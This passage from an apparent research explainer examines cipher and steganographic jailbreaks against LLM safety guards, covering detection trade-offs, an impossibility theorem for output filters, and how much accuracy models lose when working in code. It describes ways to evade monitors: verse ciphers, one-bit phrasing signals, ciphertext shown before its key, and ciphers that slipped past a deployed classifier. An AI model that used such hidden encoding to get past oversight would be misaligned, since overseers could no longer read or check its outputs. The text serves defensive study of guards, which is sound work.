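| Language practice | A Russian sentence in Latin letters |
| Constructed languages | A greeting in a language invented for a novel |
| Accessibility formats | A label in braille characters |
| Hiding spoilers | The end of a film in ROT13 |

Researchers also ask models to encode and decode text as a test. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) asked models to write harmless sentences in ROT13 and to decode others. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) treats deciphering as an ordinary reasoning task. Its prompt says that a friend has sent a note and asks for help decoding "the hidden message", which a guard trained on attacks could easily mistake for an attack.

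We don't know how often people make these requests in real chats. *ShareChat* (2025) sorts requests in conversations from five chat services into seven broad topics, such as writing and technical help, none of which is encoding. *Trust No Bot* (2024) lists the most frequent tasks in WildChat as explanation, information retrieval, code generation, text editing and story writing. Encoding requests could fall under several of these headings, so their absence from the lists suggests only that they are not among the most common.

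Measuring how often users ask for encoded output should be fairly easy. One analysis in *ShareChat* covers 142,014 conversations. If 1 in 1,000 contained such a request, there would be about 142, with a standard error of about 12. A keyword search would find most of the open requests but miss many private codes, so someone would also have to read a random sample. If 10,000 randomly chosen conversations contained no request, the true rate would probably be below 3 in 10,000.

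Users and conversations should be counted separately, because a few people can distort the result. Story writing is the most frequent task in WildChat, but *Trust No Bot* attributes this to a small number of heavy users. One programmer testing a script could similarly inflate the number of Base64 conversations.

### What blocking every cipher would cost

This example uses invented numbers because measured rates are not available. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 request encoded output, and 10 of those 1,000 conceal something harmful. Blocking every anticipated encoding would stop all 10 harmful exchanges but also 990 harmless ones, so only 1% of the blocks would be correct.

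Such a policy could still look good in a summary, because the 990 false alarms are about 0.1% of all harmless exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues allowed that refusal rate on ordinary chats.

Decoding works much better. Suppose the monitor can decode 80% of the encoded answers, and a harm classifier then catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The monitor can't read the other 200 answers. It can release them, refuse them, or escalate them to a stronger classifier that reads the whole exchange. Suppose this classifier catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

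| Policy | Harmless exchanges stopped, of 990 | Harmful exchanges stopped, of 10 | Harmful exchanges stopped if attackers use only unreadable codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every requested encoding | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| Decode, and refuse what is unreadable | 205.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Decode, and escalate what is unreadable | 27.7 | 8.2 | 5 |
| Decode, and release what is unreadable | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0 |

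The last column matters because attackers can choose their ciphers. A decoder that can read 80% of harmless ciphers may read none of the harmful ones once attackers learn which ciphers it can read. Even then, refusing only the unreadable answers stops as much harm as refusing every encoded answer, and it avoids refusing 784 harmless users.

Escalation also uses little computing power here, because the 200 unreadable answers are only 0.02% of all exchanges. The service could run a slow, compute-intensive check on each of them.

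### When to refuse

The choice between escalating and refusing depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful answer than to refuse a harmless one. If p is the probability that an unreadable answer is harmful, refusing does less damage than releasing when

cost of a missed harmful answer / cost of a wrong refusal > (1 − p) / p

In the example, 2 of the 200 unreadable answers are harmful, so p is 1% and the ratio has to exceed 99. If attackers use only unreadable codes, 10 of 208 are harmful and a ratio of about 20 is enough. The ratio could easily exceed either figure for a missed answer about making a weapon, but probably would not for one containing a crude joke. The earlier decision table's rule for sending unreadable answers to a stronger classifier should therefore be stricter when the rest of the conversation concerns a dangerous subject.

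Results on plain text also favour waiting for the answer over refusing the request. In Mishra and colleagues' data, at least 93% of answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Four of their five trained guards, when given only the prompt, flagged more safe exchanges than unsafe ones. The researchers suggest rejecting prompts outright only in the most severe categories. In other cases, a service can hold back the first tokens until the guard has checked them. An attacker who knows about this check could make the answer start harmlessly, so the guard has to keep checking the rest of the answer.

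A guard can do more than stop or release an answer. Lenin and colleagues let the service choose how to respond to an alarm. It could replace the rest of the answer with a safe one or send the finished answer for review. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a guard that never blocks. When it finds a problem in the user's message, it adds a short explanation and passes both to the main model, which decides how to answer.

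For a request in code, such a note could ask the model to add a plain version beside the encoded one. Many puzzle setters and programmers would lose nothing, though the plain version would spoil a clue that the user wanted to solve. The guard could then judge the plain version, but it would still need the key to check that the two versions match. A model that an attacker has already manipulated might also ignore the note or write a harmless plain version beside a harmful encoded one.

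## What stays hidden even when the whole exchange is read?

An exchange classifier can still miss an encoded answer when the encoded text looks like ordinary prose or the key is not in the conversation. A harmful passage can also come so late that the guard has little time to act. A theorem from 2025 shows that no practical guard can catch everything if someone builds a model to evade it. Models not built for evasion are easier to monitor because they are less accurate when they work in encoded text, though newer models lose much less accuracy than older ones.

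### Ordinary words with a second meaning

A code made of ordinary words, such as "The garden is late" for "The soup is hot", doesn't trigger an obfuscation flag, but a guard can translate it if an earlier message lists the meanings. If the user sets a riddle instead, such as "Call lunch by the place where its vegetables grow", the guard has to solve it to learn that "garden" means "soup". A small guard may fail at a riddle that the larger model solves easily.

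People who attacked Anthropic's earlier guards used metaphors and riddles in this way, but Cunningham and colleagues don't separately report how well an exchange classifier identifies these metaphors and riddles.

Hidden messages might also be detected by what readers do with a text. Detectors usually compare a text with normal writing, which fails if the message leaves no statistical trace. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) instead proposes comparing how good a reader's decisions are with and without the message. A diner who knows the code would read "The garden is late" and let the soup cool, but the sentence wouldn't help a diner who doesn't know it. This approach could work for AI agents whose actions a company records. It is less useful for a streaming chat guard, because the evidence appears only after someone has acted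 on the answer, usually where the guard can't observe it.

### Keys from outside the conversation

A model can also use a cipher it learned in earlier training, in which case the conversation contains neither the key nor a request for a code. The obfuscation flag can still fire if the code looks strange, but the guard may have no evidence of a code that looks like ordinary prose.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* shows how much a code's appearance affects whether monitors catch it. Youstra and colleagues taught models seven ciphers by fine-tuning. Five produce visibly odd text, and two hide the message in lines of verse. The table gives the share of harmful encoded questions that each monitor caught.

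| Monitor | Five odd-looking ciphers | First verse cipher | Second verse cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model without the key | 100% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 99.7% to 99.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Probe on the fine-tuned model | 96.8% to 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The researchers had told the frontier model to reject encrypted messages, so it could catch the odd-looking ciphers without decoding them. This worked much less well on the verse. The fine-tuned model had learned the ciphers, which probably explains its better results there, but a customer could train it to give false verdicts. The probe did best, although the researchers didn't test it against attackers trying to evade it.

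They also mention a method that their probes were not trained to detect, in which a model's choice between two harmless phrasings carries the message. If "The soup is hot" meant yes and "The soup's hot" meant no, nobody who didn't know about the agreement could tell that either was a signal. Each choice carries only one bit, so a long message needs many choices.

Text can also become harder to read without any hidden agreement. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The denser text is not a cipher, and it appears in the model's reasoning rather than its answers, but it shows why unexplained, hard-to-read text is weak evidence of a secret code.

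### Evidence that arrives late

A long harmless opening gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm, so the developer may need a stricter threshold. Suppose the developer wants at most 1% of harmless answers to trigger an alarm, and errors at different checks are independent. With 10 checks per answer, each check can have a false positive rate of about 0.1%. With 100 checks, the rate must be about 0.01%. If scores follow a normal distribution and harmful passages score four standard deviations above harmless ones on average, the stricter threshold cuts the chance of catching a harmful passage in one check from 82% to 61%.

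An answer can also present encoded text before the key to it. Suppose a model writes "Ka mivo len dastu" and explains the four words several paragraphs later. Nobody without the word list can read the sentence when it appears, and the user has already seen it by the time the list arrives. The guard can still prevent the user from understanding it by stopping the answer before the list is complete, unless the user already has the list.

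### The impossibility theorem

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some hidden messages are beyond the reach of any efficient filter. Their proofs use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The creator picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n, a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

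s = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. The creator can use a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The shortcut also gives 16, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits and a far larger t.

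To hide a message, the researchers encrypt it with a key that only the puzzle's solution reveals. They then use the encrypted message in place of the random numbers that normally decide which token a model picks. Because the encrypted message looks random, the model picks tokens with almost the same probabilities as usual. Someone who knows those probabilities can recover the encrypted message from the text, but still has to solve the puzzle to read it. The text must also allow enough choice of tokens to encode the message, so the method fails when a user asks for one exact sentence.

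Ball and colleagues prove separate results for filters on requests and filters on answers.

| | Filter on requests | Filter on answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter reads | The request | The request and the answer |
| The filter's computing power | Much less than the model's | May exceed the model's, but is too little to solve the puzzle |
| Who solves the puzzle | The model | An idealised judge of harm |

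In the theorem on requests, the model has to solve the puzzle to find its hidden instruction, so a filter with as much computing power could solve it too. The theorem therefore applies only to filters that are much weaker than the model. For answers, the model only has to create the puzzle, so the puzzle can be far harder. Under the theorem on answers, for any ordinary model whose answers vary enough, there is an altered model whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no filter can distinguish them from the ordinary model's answers appreciably better than by guessing, even with a very generous time limit.

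### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem on answers covers exchange classifiers, because it allows the filter to read both the request and the answer. But in the formal proof, the ordinary model receives no request, and the altered model doesn't receive the hidden message as a normal prompt. The proof therefore doesn't address a user who openly asks for a code or defines one in the conversation, and it gives no reason to think that reading such a request is useless.

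The proof also depends on an unusual standard of harm. The text counts as harmful because an idealised judge with unlimited computing time solves the puzzle and rates the hidden message. A person who wanted to use that message would have to solve the same puzzle or know the secret primes. In ordinary misuse, the user has to be able to read the answer, so there is often something a guard can detect too.

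Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their theorem on requests behaves in a contrived way, but they argue that security flaws that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. This is a good reason to take the theorem as a warning, but it doesn't show how likely a deployed model is to behave like the one in the proof. Youstra and colleagues tried to teach a model two stronger ciphers, including a simple version of the widely used RSA system, but it couldn't write harmful answers in either. They expect future models to learn more sophisticated ciphers.

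The result also holds only if nobody can speed up repeated squaring without knowing the primes. Decades of experience support this assumption, but no one has proved it, and a large quantum computer would break the puzzle. Such assumptions can weaken as methods improve. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to find new weaknesses in a scheme called Hawk and in a reduced version of the encryption standard AES. Neither finding affects repeated squaring.

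Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee its safety. Their theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches most harmful answers from ordinary models. It also doesn't cover probes, but that doesn't guarantee they would succeed.

### What encoding costs the model

A code that defeats the guard is little use to an attacker if the model makes serious mistakes while using it. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each. It fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. A reader could interpret both kinds of disguised answer without seeing the request.

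Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and defined it as

jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy under attack / accuracy without it)

In "The Jailbreak Tax", researchers made models refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where answers can be checked, and then attacked those refusals. They counted only the questions that the model answered, so a refusal wouldn't look like a loss of ability. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while others cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

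Older models also struggled with simple ciphers, especially when writing them. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of "good deeds bring joy" with each letter shifted by six. GPT-4o decoded it correctly after listing the letter substitutions, but when asked to encode the phrase, it skipped that step and wrote text that decodes to "goon deeds bring joty". A reader could guess the intended words, but a wrong digit in a measurement would be harder to correct. In *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (2025), GPT-4 solved 3.5% of a set of mathematics problems when the text used a reversed alphabet.

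In an informal test, Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, found that even fast models without extended reasoning could read a message in ROT13, a letter-shift cipher. Anthropic's safety filters paused his chat with Claude Opus 4.6, although the message only asked the model to call him Christopher if it understood.

### A shrinking cost

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 attacks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five sets of science questions. Scores fell by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. The table gives the results on GPQA Diamond, with losses calculated from the published scores.

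| Model | Plain text | Average under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest reasoning effort | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |

Extra reasoning accounts for most of the improvement across the last three rows, so an attacker can reduce the loss by using more computing time as well as by waiting for a better model. But on questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, Opus 4.6's score still fell from 97.0% to 73.2% at its highest reasoning effort.

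These averages probably understate how much encoding an answer reduces a model's performance. They include nine attacks without ciphers, which reduced strong models' performance only slightly. Most of the ciphers also disguised the question rather than the answer, so the model could often decode the question and then reason in plain text. The study covers only Claude models and multiple-choice questions.

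A preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to sustained work in cipher. They gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 multi-step biology research tasks. The model tended to decode its instructions once and continue in plain text, which a monitor could read, so the researchers told it to stay in cipher. Even then, it encoded only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Its scores fell by 40% on average across nine attacks, five of them ciphers, but by only 1.7% with ROT13.

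Zhu and colleagues also tested the attacks against Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but models using them lost about a third of their accuracy. Most other attacks almost never got past it. The test included no harmless messages in cipher, so it doesn't show whether the classifier decoded what it blocked or reacted to its form. The most effective attack, which used no cipher, got past the classifier at least 92% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The researchers therefore advise developers not to assume that attacks will make a model less capable when they argue that it is safe.

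A model may also be able to decode ciphers that its guard can't. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and Anthropic fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to make the exchange classifier in its probe-based cascade. The fine-tuning may have narrowed the gap, but developers should still test the model and the guard on the same harmless ciphers whenever they update either one.
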